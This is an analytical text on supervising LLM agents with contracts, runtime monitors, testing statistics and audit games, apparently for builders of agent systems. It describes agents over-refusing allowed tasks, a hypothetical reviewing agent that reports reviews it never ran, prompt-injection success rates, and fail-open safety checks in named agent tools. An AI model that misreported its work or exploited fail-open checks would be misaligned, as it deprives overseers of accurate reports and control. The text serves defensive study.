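Besides judging the quality of work and counting its cost, we can check the order of an agent's actions. The theory for this comes from the design of physical systems such as aircraft and cars. An assume-guarantee contract has an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G about the component, and the component satisfies the contract if G holds in every run in which A holds. A and G resemble a precondition and a postcondition, but they can describe the whole run, while Meyer's conditions apply at its start and end.

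Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply this to agents in a system called ContrAgent. It records the agent's tool calls in order and tests each against simple predicates, for example whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an amount is below a limit. No language model takes part in the checking, so the same record always produces the same verdict. The rule "no release before a review" looks like this:

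(¬release U review) ∨ G ¬release

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". Either the agent makes no release until it has called for a review, or it never makes a release. ContrAgent turns the rule into a small state machine and updates it at every call. At any point, the contract has one of three verdicts:

- ACTIVE means that neither the assumption nor the guarantee has failed for good.
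- FAIL means that the guarantee has failed for good, while the assumption has not.
- IDLE means that the assumption has failed for good, so the contract no longer binds the agent.

Suppose the release agent opens a patch and then proposes to release it without a review. Opening the patch leaves the contract ACTIVE, but the release would make it FAIL, because the review must come before the release and a later review can't fix the order. ContrAgent blocks the release call before the tool runs, removes it from the record and reports the missing step to the agent. If the agent then requests a review and proposes the release again, ContrAgent allows it.

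An agent can still have duties to carry out when ContrAgent reports ACTIVE. For example, a rule that every release must be followed by a notice to users can't fail while the session is running, since the notice may still come. ContrAgent reminds the agent of such duties at the end of the session and records FAIL if they remain undone.

A contract's assumptions affect whether an agent is held responsible for breaking a rule. If the contract assumed that the review service never returns an error, one error would change the verdict to IDLE, and the agent could then release the patch unreviewed without failing a later evaluation of the record. An agent can always refrain from a release, so the rule against unreviewed releases should have no assumption. The risk is smaller in a live session, because ContrAgent blocks any event that would lead to IDLE or FAIL.

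The rule as written also counts a call for a review even if the review crashes, and it lets one review permit every later release, including releases of other patches. ContrAgent's predicates can express a stricter version, in which the review tool must have returned "passed" and the patch identifiers must match. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, by Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), suggests also requiring a verification within a fixed number of steps before any action with outside effects. Their framework identifies the first step that broke a rule and saves the run for replay. It also injects faults such as timeouts, which would show whether a crashed review lets a patch through. Paduraru and colleagues have not yet reported an empirical study.

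Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare, with 40 tasks per domain. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written procedures allowed some of the requests but not others.

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
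| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's advantage also grew with the number of rules. With ten or more rules, an agent that had the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of allowed tasks because it refused too many of them.

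This benchmark suits the method because it supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions. The same contracts caught a smaller share of unsafe runs, about 75%, in recorded sessions from 23 models. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all of the misses to rules missing from the contracts. In a replay of prompt-injection attacks, in which hostile text in a tool's output steers the agent, ContrAgent cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no harmful tool call, so ContrAgent had nothing to block. Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

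A violation rate can depend heavily on the choice of rules. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but no task was free of violations across all four. The main cause was a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 completed 19% to 59% of tasks in all four attempts with no violation.

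For process guarantees, ContrAgent can confirm that the review call came before the release call and what the review tool returned, but not that the tool examined the patch. It also relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately, and it must run where it can observe both calls. Under A2A, the release agent receives only the reviewing agent's answer, so its own monitor cannot check which files the reviewer opened. A proof-carrying contract would require the provider to attach evidence of the step itself.

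### How guarantees combine along a chain

When one agent's output is another's input, their contracts have to fit together. Bhardwaj gives four conditions that are sufficient for a chain from agent A to agent B:

1. A's output has the type that B expects.
2. A's postcondition, together with whatever the handover ensures, implies B's precondition.
3. B's rules forbid nothing that A's rules allow.
4. After any recovery by A, the result still meets B's precondition.

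The fourth condition is easy to overlook. If the coding agent repairs a patch after the review, the release agent still receives a patch of the right type, but the review no longer applies to it.

Explicit handovers seem to help. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) built a layer on A2A in which each agent's contract lists the items it must receive and the items it must produce, such as a review log. Work moves to the next stage only after a check. On a set of short programming tasks, failures fell from 112 to 34 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 256 to 92 with GPT-4.1-nano. On larger projects, they fell from 67 to 29 and from 103 to 90, respectively. A language model counted the failures. The study did not test the contracts separately from the message format and the stage checks, so we can't tell which of them helped.

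Even when agents' contracts fit together, a chain of agents is less reliable than each agent in it. Suppose each of five agents does its part correctly 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chain is correct with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Bhardwaj adds four handovers that each succeed 98% of the time, which lowers the probability to 71%.

Even if the agents' failures are not independent, the chain of five is correct at least 75% of the time. Each agent fails on at most 5% of jobs, so together they spoil at most 25%, which happens if no two ever fail on the same job. If all five always fail on the same jobs, the chain is correct 95% of the time. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, which moves a chain's success rate towards 95%. It also makes them poor checkers of each other, because a checker is likely to miss errors it would have made itself.

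*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, by Mittal (2026), considers a check after each agent that catches a share of its errors. If each of five agents errs 5% of the time, and the check catches half of the errors and has them corrected, the error rate at each stage falls to 2.5% and the chain is correct with probability 0.975⁵, or 88%. If a caught error only stops the job, 77% of jobs come out right, the same as with no check, while about 12% stop and about 11% reach the end with an error.

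Mittal also simulates a market of agents, in which chains of five are right about 5% of the time without a trust system and more than 80% of the time with one. Most of this gain comes from better agents, because the simulation compares unchecked agents that are right 55% of the time with agents that are right 92% of the time and are also checked. With the same check, chains of the 55% agents would be right only 28% of the time, while chains of the 92% agents would be right 66% of the time without it. Mittal assumes the 55% and 92% rates and presents the simulation as an illustration.

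### How many tests support a service level

All of these calculations need a figure for each agent, and a provider's word is a poor source for it. A caller can test the agent instead. Suppose it runs n tests and every one passes. If the true success rate were only 99%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99ⁿ. To claim "at least 99%" with 95% confidence, the caller needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

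0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 passes in a row. For 99.9%, it takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed with no failures is three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. If the caller wants to allow for one failure, it needs to plan 473 tests for the 99% claim.

By this measure, small experiments support only modest promises. In Bhardwaj's main experiment, GPT-5.2 broke no hard rule in its 30 sessions under contract, which supports a compliance rate of at least 90%. Good providers can also fail the test. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time meets the 99% level but has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests in a row.

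A caller that only needs to tell a good provider from a clearly worse one can stop testing earlier. Bhardwaj recommends a sequential test, a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. To decide between a success rate of 95% and one of 90%, the caller keeps a running score. Each pass adds ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.054, and each failure subtracts ln 2, or about 0.693. The caller accepts the provider if the score reaches 2.94 and rejects it if the score reaches −2.94, with a 5% risk of error either way. The caller can accept after 55 passes with no failures, and each failure adds about 13 to the number of passes needed. A provider with a true success rate of 95% needs about 159 tests on average.

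Bhardwaj presents this as a 60- to 120-fold reduction from the 18,445 tests that a standard method needs. However, the standard method has the harder task of estimating the rate to within one percentage point, and much of the reduction comes from not requiring that precision.

All of these tests require someone to know whether each result was right. That is easy to check for a format guarantee, but for a process guarantee, 2,995 messages with the status "passed" don't show that the guarantee was kept 2,995 times. The caller would have to establish that each review took place, or plant flaws in patches and see whether the reviewer finds them. The caller can also gather the evidence over time by spot-checking a randomly chosen share of real results, if the losses this prevents justify the work.

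The evidence also applies only to the agent that the caller tested. A new model behind the same name may be better or worse, and the earlier test results can't show whether it has improved. Mittal proposes that providers publish a success rate together with the test set, the date, the model version, the input length at which accuracy starts to fall, and an expiry date. A change of version would invalidate the earlier evidence and call for new tests. This works only if the caller learns of the change, so the contract should require the provider to announce it.

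A change in the tasks has the same effect, even if the model does not change. Suppose a reviewing agent handles 99.9% of short patches correctly but only 95% of long ones. If one patch in ten is long, its overall rate is 99.4%, which meets a service level of 99%. If half the patches are long, the rate falls to 97.5%. An attacker who can submit patches could send only the kind the agent gets wrong, and no rate measured on ordinary work would apply.

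## Do agent systems in use enforce the guarantees they rely on?

A contract with an agent whose output varies protects the caller only if some ordinary program tests the contract's conditions. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examined to what extent developers write such tests, using 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. At each of these call sites, the program builds a request, sends it to a model and acts on the reply, so the program is the caller and the model is the provider. The systems include coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, agents that operate a web browser, research tools and personal assistants.

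Unlike the postconditions of Meyer's routines, a model call's postcondition "never holds by construction", as Weng and colleagues put it. It is guaranteed only where the surrounding program tests the reply.

### How to find a check that is missing

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so one way to look for missing checks is to start from faults that people have noticed. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, reviewed more than 3,000 issue reports from 100 open-source applications, looked for similar faults elsewhere in the code, and catalogued 546 defects. They found more than three types of defect in 77% of the applications, and model output in a format the program could not use in 26%. But a catalogue of defects can't show what share of the necessary checks is missing.

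To measure that share, Weng and colleagues needed a list of the checks each call site ought to have, written without reference to the checks it does have. Four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, did this work in separate contexts:

1. The first agent reads the code and describes the call site's task, including its inputs, what it must achieve and how the program uses the result. Every statement must remain true if a developer replaces the current prompt, parser and checks.
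2. The second receives only this description. It lists the ways the call could fail and writes an expected contract, a set of constraints that would prevent those failures.
3. The third receives only the code and extracts the implemented contract, meaning the constraints that the program already imposes, with the line numbers as evidence.
4. The fourth compares the two contracts and gives each expected constraint a verdict.

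The second agent has no access to the code because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook what the code omits. The agent may include a constraint only if it can describe a concrete failure that the constraint would prevent. The constraint must also accept all legitimate output and cover something the other constraints do not.

Three of the study's authors reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgements in all. Two of them labelled each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They checked most steps in full and sampled the two largest. When they reviewed the expected contracts, they had no access to the code either.

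### What the replies control

The study also traced what each program does with the replies. One reply can contain several outputs, such as a tool call and a message to the user, and the 496 call sites produce 917 outputs. Of these, 48% either can determine what the program does next or are run as code. No person sees 73% of these outputs before they take effect.

Free text, rather than a choice from a short list, makes up 40% of the outputs that reach control flow or execution. For instance, when a reply names files, the coding agent Aider adds all of them to its conversation, and nine systems run code that the model wrote. In six systems, one model's output feeds another in a chain, with up to 12 steps in the research tool STORM. The share of outputs that reach a decision rises from 48% to 54% when those that reach one through such a chain are included.

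### Three levels of assurance

Weng and colleagues sort constraints by how strongly the program makes them hold. Suppose the release agent must not install a patch that nobody has reviewed:

- A prompt-only constraint is an instruction that the program never verifies. The release agent's prompt tells it not to install unreviewed patches.
- A code-checked constraint is one that the program tests. It looks up the review status before it runs the install tool, and refuses if the status is wrong.
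- A capability-bound constraint is impossible to break by construction, because the model lacks the means. The release agent has no install tool, and a separate program installs patches from a list that only the review service can write to.

A model can break a constraint stated only in its prompt, either by mistake or because its input contains hostile instructions. A constraint checked in code fails only if the check has a bug. The third level removes that risk too, as long as the program actually withholds the capability.

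Of the 5,017 constraints that the systems implement, 70.5% are code-checked and 7.6% are capability-bound. The rest are prompt-only, some of them necessarily, since no program can test whether a model has followed an instruction to reason carefully. But 268 of the prompt-only constraints concern only the form of the reply, which code can always check. For example, TradingAgents, a system for financial analysis, prompts its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but then tests only whether the reply contains a tool call.

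Only 25% of the constraints that require a capability limit under the expected contract have one. Another 40% have a code check instead, and 8% have a prompt instruction. Developers also don't protect riskier call sites any better. Capability limits enforce 6.7% of constraints where an output reaches control flow or execution, compared with 9.8% elsewhere.

### Why most call sites have checks but few satisfy their contract

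Most call sites (82%) have code checks both before and after the call. Yet the programs leave 63% of the expected constraints unmet, and only 5.3% of call sites have a complete contract. The typical call site meets a third of its expected constraints.

Existing checks mostly test a reply's form, but the contract also covers its meaning. After a call, programs most often extract the usable part of the reply (557 constraints) or handle errors and retry (479). Only 114 constraints test whether a value belongs to a permitted list or range. The agent Goose, for example, accepts the names of tools it never offered to the model.

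The mismatch is largest after the call, where almost every implemented constraint is a code check and the expected constraints are most often unmet:

| Stage | Implemented constraints that code checks or capability limits enforce | Expected constraints that are unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 99% | 62% |
| In the request | 33% | 47% |
| After the call | at least 97% | 72% |

Much of the remaining difference comes from how the two figures are counted. A call site counts towards the 82% if it has any check on each side of the call, but towards the 5.3% only if it meets every expected constraint. A typical task has four. If programs met each constraint independently 90% of the time, 66% of such tasks would have a complete contract. At the observed rate of 37%, about 2% would. The 5.3% therefore follows largely from the 63% of constraints that programs miss, and adds little evidence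 of poor protection.

The 63% figure depends on a strict standard. A program meets a constraint only by enforcing it at the right stage, at the required level and on every path through the code. For 39% of the expected constraints, the program enforces only part of what is needed, and for 4% it enforces the constraint too late or too weakly. It has no matching check for 15%, and for 5% it permits what the constraint forbids. A more lenient count that included only the last two groups would give 20%.

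Both counts depend on a reconstruction of what each call site should check, and another analyst might have included different constraints. The two reviewers' agreement on the expected contracts was 0.95 by Gwet's AC1 but 0.60 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low when reviewers accept nearly every item, as they did here, even if they rarely disagree. Both measures show only that two people accepted the same list, which is easier than writing the same list independently.

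The reviewers also found that 48 task descriptions contained details of the existing code, which could have made the expected contracts too similar to the implemented ones. Leaving out those 48 descriptions changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

The call sites are unevenly spread across the 40 systems. JARVIS, STORM and Agent S supply 130 of the 496, while Codex supplies two. This does not seem to distort the main result, because the median system leaves 64% of its expected constraints unmet, almost the same as the overall figure. Individual systems range from 33% to 85%. All 40 are popular open-source projects, each examined in a single version, and closed-source commercial agents may do better or worse.

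### Checks that exist but do not protect

A check that crashes or gets no usable answer can block the action (failing closed), as Li recommends, or let it go ahead (failing open). MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the fault as falling back after an error to a less secure state than other available options.

STORM writes long articles on topics that users supply. Before it starts, it prompts a model to judge whether the topic is appropriate and to reply either "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The program rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". Any other reply counts as approval, including a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer. The same function has an error handler that rejects the topic if the check crashes, but an unexpected reply does not trigger it. Approving the topic only if the reply is exactly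 "Yes." would be safer. Constrained decoding could also limit the model to the two requested replies, but the model could still approve an inappropriate topic.

The release agent could have the same fault. If its program blocks a patch only when the status is "flaw_found", it will install patches with the status "error" or "not_run". Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 patches are flawed and that a review finds 80% of flaws, but that the reviewer crashes on 5% of patches at random. A release agent that fails open installs those 50 patches unreviewed. About five of them are flawed, and a working review would have stopped four. A release agent that fails closed holds back all 50, including about 45 sound patches that someone then has to review again. Failing open avoids that delay and lets through only about four more flaws if crashes are random, but anyone who can write a patch that makes the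 reviewer crash can get any flaw past the check.

Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an optional policy check with this weakness. Before a tool call, the check sends a model the proposed call and a security policy, and requests one of three verdicts: allow the call, deny it or refer it to the user. The program allows the call if the model's reply is empty, if the program can't parse the reply, or if the request to the model fails. Five of the six return paths in the code allow the call. Two later safeguards would block the call if the check reported an error, but these failures don't trigger them because the check turns each one into an ordinary approval.

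The check appears to be the feature that the settings reference for Gemini CLI lists as `security.enableConseca`. It is off by default and uses a model both to write security policies and to enforce them. The name comes from a design that two Google researchers describe in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025). In that design, a model writes a policy for each task, using only information that an attacker can't alter, but ordinary code enforces it. The code compares every proposed action with the policy and blocks whatever the policy does not allow, including any action without a rule. When a tool has no policy, Gemini CLI's check instead evaluates it against an empty policy.

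Tsai and Bagdasarian tested their design on 20 computer tasks. The agent completed 12.0 on average, compared with 14.0 with no policy and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. It also refused to follow instructions in an inbox message to forward emails, unless the user had asked it to carry out such instructions. This was a small early test with a model from 2024. Enforcement in code also can't correct a policy that the model wrote badly.

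Skyvern, which operates websites through a browser, has a policy engine that checks each action the model proposes, but it does not enforce the engine's decisions. In tests of one harmful action, the engine denied the action every time, yet it went ahead in four of five runs because the code that carries out actions never reads the engine's decision.

Agents can similarly ignore warnings. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested seven open models on tasks in which a service returned a wrong count without reporting an error. With no safeguard, agents passed on a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. When a check flagged the count but left the decision to the agent, the agent still reported it in 77.4% of the flagged runs. When the program enforced the verdict of a second model that had only the agent's own results, 70.8% of runs still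 ended with a wrong count. A check therefore needs both evidence of the fault and code that acts on its verdict.

A sound check may also cover only some of the paths to an action. The coding agent SWE-agent limits each reply to one action, but only when the reply arrives as a function call. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that its input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and its output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, so in a chain of three agents, neither kind covers the middle one. OpenAI recommends placing the check next to the tool that has the outside effect. For the release agent, this means checking the review status inside the install tool, so that every installation goes through the check.

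### How many gaps matter when the systems run

Weng and colleagues traced each of the 1,697 unmet constraints by hand and found that 83% do not create a route to serious harm. In 716 cases the gap arises before the model replies, and in 303 another check stops the bad value. Others concern values that never reach security-relevant code.

This screening looked for security failures, such as unauthorised actions, and excluded gaps that lead only to a crash or a poor result. A caller may still care about those gaps. STORM, for instance, can write an empty section into an article. The screening also excluded code that runs only in a non-default configuration. That rule might exclude an optional check such as Gemini CLI's, although anyone who switches it on depends on it.

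That left 290 gaps that an attacker or a model error could exploit. Enforcing the missing constraint would block or narrow the route to harm for 114 of them, which come from 60 underlying faults. The researchers rated nine of these faults critical and 21 high in severity. They triggered 38 of the 60 in tests. In 36 of those cases a real model produced the harmful reply, and the other two involved no model call.

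Some guarantees fail even without an attacker. JARVIS gives its model a list of candidate tools for each task. In a test where the list was empty, the model made up identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue, and in all five runs JARVIS selected a tool that was not on the list. Checking that the chosen tool was on the list would have prevented this.

Of the 22 mechanisms that did not trigger, 15 were stopped only because the model refused to produce the harmful reply or a filter in the hosting service blocked it. An operator who changes the model could lose that protection without changing any code. The tests used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash and at most ten wordings per mechanism, so they show that a fault can trigger but not how often it would with each system's usual model.

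Actions that the program runs without validation account for 23 of the 114 gaps. Fail-open handling accounts for one, although the study found 146 cases of it. The tests may have missed much of the risk from fail-open handling, because they checked mainly for harmful replies, and a check that fails open does its damage when there is no usable reply.

For each of the 38 mechanisms that triggered, Weng and colleagues wrote the smallest patch that enforced the missing constraint. The patches, which ranged from 1 to 366 lines, stopped the original test case for all 38 mechanisms and a variation of it for 35. The systems' existing tests could be run for only 19 of the patched mechanisms, and all of those tests passed. For the other 19, there is less evidence that the patch doesn't disrupt legitimate work. The researchers sent the patches to the systems' maintainers, so some of the faults may no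 longer exist.

Changing the prompt was less dependable. In three cases, the fix only labelled outside text as untrusted. The label removed the harmful effect in one case and made no difference in another. The third case had shown no harmful effect before the fix.

The code patches closed 23 of the 38 mechanisms completely. Many of the other 15 need more than a small patch can supply, such as stronger isolation for model-written code or a judgement about what a reply means.

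## When does it pay to rely on a guarantee instead of checking it?

Skipping a check is a mistake only if the check would have prevented enough damage to justify the effort. For the release agent, this depends on how much effort a second review takes, how much damage a flaw does, and how often the reviewing agent reports a review it never ran. The frequency of these false reports may depend on whether anyone checks.

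### Why some results are cheap to check

Finding a mathematical proof can take months, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a program can usually check every step in minutes. Tests for a function that took an hour to write may run in a second. In both cases, the result contains what the checker needs.

A verdict of "no flaws" from a safety review is hard to confirm because it covers every line of the patch and every way of attacking it. The caller has to search again, which takes about as much work as the first search. Confirming a reported flaw takes much less work, because the reviewer can name the line and supply an input that triggers it.

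*From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) divides verification cost into three parts. Representation cost is the effort of putting a result into a checkable form, checking cost is the resources the checks consume, and trust cost is the effort of judging how reliable and complete the checks are. A formal proof has a high representation cost and a low checking cost. A test suite takes few resources to run, but working out which cases it misses can take longer than writing the function it tests.

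Checking a result can also take little computation when two parties dispute it. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system for buying computation from strangers. It runs on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain and that can run only small computations. If a challenger disputes a result, the provider publishes fingerprints of the computation's state at, say, ten evenly spaced points. The challenger names the first fingerprint that differs from its own, and the two repeat the procedure between that point and the one before it. For a computation of a million steps, six rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, which Ethereum can then run.

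This works only if a correct computation always goes through the same steps. Two runs of a language model on the same patch may differ starting with the first sentence without either being wrong, so this method can't trace a disagreement between two reviewers to a faulty step.

### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until it can verify each part with an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

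Part of a safety review splits easily into separate checks that ordinary programs can run, such as whether a patch contains a password, whether every database query goes through an approved function, and whether the login tests still pass. The caller then has to trust the reviewing agent for less of the review.

The rest of the review concerns how the parts work together. Suppose one change in a patch lets users upload files, and another makes the server run any program in a certain folder. Each change may pass its own checks, but if uploads land in that folder, a stranger can run programs on the server. Tomašev and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which someone splits a harmful goal into tasks that each look harmless, and the harm appears only when the results are combined.

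Splitting a task also adds overhead, because each part needs its own contract and check. Tomašev and colleagues expect this overhead to exceed the value of delegating for tasks below a "complexity floor". For tasks that are hard to split, such as open-ended research, they see a need for either a highly trusted provider or expensive oversight. A caller that applied the rule strictly would have to do such tasks itself. It could also replace the review with a list of the parts it can check, but a "passed" result would then guarantee less, and the contract should make that clear.

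### When a second review pays

For the part that remains, the caller can compare the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. Let q be the probability that a patch reported as "passed" has a flaw, d the share of flaws that a check finds, L the loss from a flaw and c the cost of the check. If the check raises no false alarms, it pays when

q × d × L > c

In the patch example, a review costs $2 and finds 80% of flaws, and a flaw that gets through costs $100. If the reviewing agent ran every review it reported, q is 20 out of 920, or about 2.2%. A second, independent review saves 0.0217 × 0.8 × $100, or $1.74 on average. This is less than its $2 cost, so the release agent should rely on the report.

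Now suppose that the reviewing agent skips the review for a share f of all patches and reports "passed" each time. Per patch submitted, it passes 0.92 of those it reviews and all of those it skips, or 0.92(1 − f) + f in total. Of these, 0.02(1 − f) + 0.1f are flawed, since 10% of unreviewed patches have a flaw. The flawed share of passed patches is therefore

q = (0.02 + 0.08f) / (0.92 + 0.08f)

A second review pays once q exceeds $2/$80, or 2.5%. Solving for f gives 0.003/0.078, or about 3.8%.

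| Share of reviews skipped | Flawed share of passed patches | Average saving from a $2 second review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | $1.74 |
| 3.8% | 2.5% | $2.00 |
| 10% | 3.0% | $2.41 |
| 50% | 6.3% | $5.00 |
| 100% | 10.0% | $8.00 |

The threshold of about 4% depends heavily on the other figures. If a flaw costs more than $115, a second review saves money even when the provider never skips its own review. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same flaws as the first, the second review saves less and the threshold rises.

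The rule also means that reviewing a random half of the patches again is never the best choice if f is fixed. Each second review has the same expected value, so the caller should review every patch again or none. It should select some patches for a second review only if it can tell which are riskier, for instance because they are long or change the login code. Random spot checks are still useful because they can change f or measure it.

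A check has no value if the caller would do the same thing whatever the result. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models take this into account. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, test it or take over the work. The instructions gave all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step.

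In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two collaborators before deciding whether to replace one of them. Testing cost more than it was worth in 32 of these, but six of the seven models repeatedly paid for it. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free, because no result could have improved the next decision. One of the other tests cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046.

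GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the 324 scenarios, so current models can do the calculation. Outside a benchmark, however, the caller isn't given the value of f. When the figures are known, a few lines of code can apply the rule more reliably than a model.

### Audits and penalties

So far f has been fixed, but the provider may be able to choose it. The reviewing agent's operator saves $2 each time the agent skips a review. Suppose the caller audits the reports on a share a of the patches, an audit always reveals whether the review took place, and the contract sets a $40 penalty for a skipped review. Skipping a review then gains the operator $2 − a × $40 on average. The gain is zero at an audit rate of 5%, and skipping loses money at any higher rate.

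If audits miss some skips, the caller needs more audits. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models this as a probability λ that an inspection catches a violator. With λ = 50%, the caller would have to audit 10% of the patches to remove the gain from skipping.

The penalty must also be collectable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the provider deposit a stake before it starts work. The result then counts as accepted unless the caller challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. The stake protects the caller if the provider disappears, and the bond discourages frivolous challenges.

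A caller has no reason to keep up a 5% audit rate if the audits find nothing. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard version, in which citizens may commit a crime and inspectors may look for one. In the patch example, the provider decides whether to skip and the caller decides whether to audit, and neither knows the other's choice.

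Suppose an audit costs $0.50. If it reveals a skipped review, the caller can buy the review for $2 and prevent $8 of losses on average, so catching a skip is worth $6 before the cost of the audit. The table shows each side's average gain or loss compared with a genuine review and no audit, assuming the caller does not receive the penalty.

| | Caller audits | Caller does not audit |
|---|---|---|
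| Provider skips the review | Provider −$38, caller −$2.50 | Provider +$2, caller −$8 |
| Provider runs the review | Provider $0, caller −$0.50 | Provider $0, caller $0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the provider always runs the review, the caller does best to stop auditing. The provider then does best to skip, which makes audits worthwhile again, and so on. The only equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, is one in which both choose at random. Each must choose at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

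- The caller is indifferent when the cost of an audit equals its expected benefit, $0.50 = f × $6, so the provider skips f = 8.3% of the reviews.
- The provider is indifferent when the gain from a skip equals the expected penalty, $2 = a × $40, so the caller audits a = 5% of the patches.

The penalty does not appear in the equation for f. Doubling it to $80 halves the audit rate to 2.5%, but the provider still skips 8.3% of the reviews. Ishikawa and Fontanari call this the central paradox of law enforcement. They credit the underlying point to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who argued that people wrongly treat the chance of being caught as fixed, when it is the choice of an opponent who reacts.

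In this model, the skipping rate falls if audits become cheaper or if catching a skip becomes more valuable to the caller. If the caller receives the $40, catching a skip is worth $46 and the skipping rate drops to 1.1%. But the caller would then also profit from false accusations, so someone both sides accept would have to do the audit.

The game also leaves out the option of a second review for every patch. At a skipping rate of 8.3%, a second review would save about $2.30 per passed patch and cost $2, so it would be worthwhile. But it would not prove that the first review never happened, so the provider could skip every first review without risking a penalty, and the caller would pay for two reviews of each patch but receive only one.

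Ishikawa and Fontanari dispute the claim that penalties are useless. In their simulations, players in populations of limited size copy others who did better, rather than calculating an equilibrium. The rates of crime and inspection move in cycles until one behaviour dies out by chance. With a high penalty, crime usually dies out. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also work well, and medium ones work worst. When inspectors are very rare, the size of the penalty stops mattering. These results depend on the copying rule, but they show that the paradox does not hold for every way people or firms adapt.

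### Committing to an audit rate in advance

The caller can escape the paradox by committing to an audit rate before the provider acts. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses this "inspector leadership", an idea that goes back to Michael Maschler in 1966. The inspector announces a rate and uses a random device that the other side can verify, such as a roulette wheel, to decide when to inspect. The inspected party complies because it can no longer hope that inspections will stop. The inspector is better off than without the commitment, even though the inspection rate is the same, and the inspected party is no worse off.

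At an audit rate of exactly 5%, the provider in the patch example does equally well by reviewing or skipping, so the caller should audit slightly more often. At 6%, each skipped review costs the provider $0.40 on average. Over 1,000 patches, the caller pays $30 for 60 audits, and a provider that responds to incentives skips no reviews. Without a commitment to this audit rate, the provider skips 83 reviews, and the caller is about $667 worse off than with an honest provider, whether or not the caller audits.

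The caller has to be truly committed to auditing, because once the provider complies, each audit wastes money on that patch. A person might quietly drop the audits after a few clean months. If the caller is a program, publishing its code and letting both sides confirm each random draw makes this harder. The draw must come after the provider submits its report, because a provider that knows which patches the caller will audit can review only those.

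The provider also must not be able to tell when the audits have run out. In von Stengel's model, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections for a longer period. The inspected party can count them, and it complies while any remain, then violates at every opportunity after the last one. A quota of 60 audits a month could have this effect. A separate random draw for each patch avoids it because any patch might still be audited.

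### Which reports to check

A contract can also make verification depend on what the provider reports. Townsend (1979) studied this for loans and insurance in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In the model, a firm's income is random, and only the firm knows it unless someone pays for an audit. The investor and the firm agree in advance which incomes will lead to an audit and how much the firm pays in each case.

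Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the firm's income, because the firm would always report whichever income carried the lowest payment. So the firm must pay the same amount for every income it reports without an audit. To share risk, the contract must let the firm pay less when it does badly, and a report of doing badly needs an audit. The best contract without random audits therefore looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed sum and is audited only if it reports that it can't, as in a bankruptcy. An insurance policy with a deductible works the same way, since nobody examines losses too small to claim.

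The same reasoning suggests auditing the reports that a provider would gain by faking. Those are the "passed" reports, because a provider could skip the review, report "passed" and still collect the fee. A "flaw_found" report includes a line number that the caller can inspect. A "not_run" report needs no audit if it forfeits the fee, because the provider gains nothing by faking it. If the caller instead paid a bonus for each flaw, it would have to verify the flaws too.

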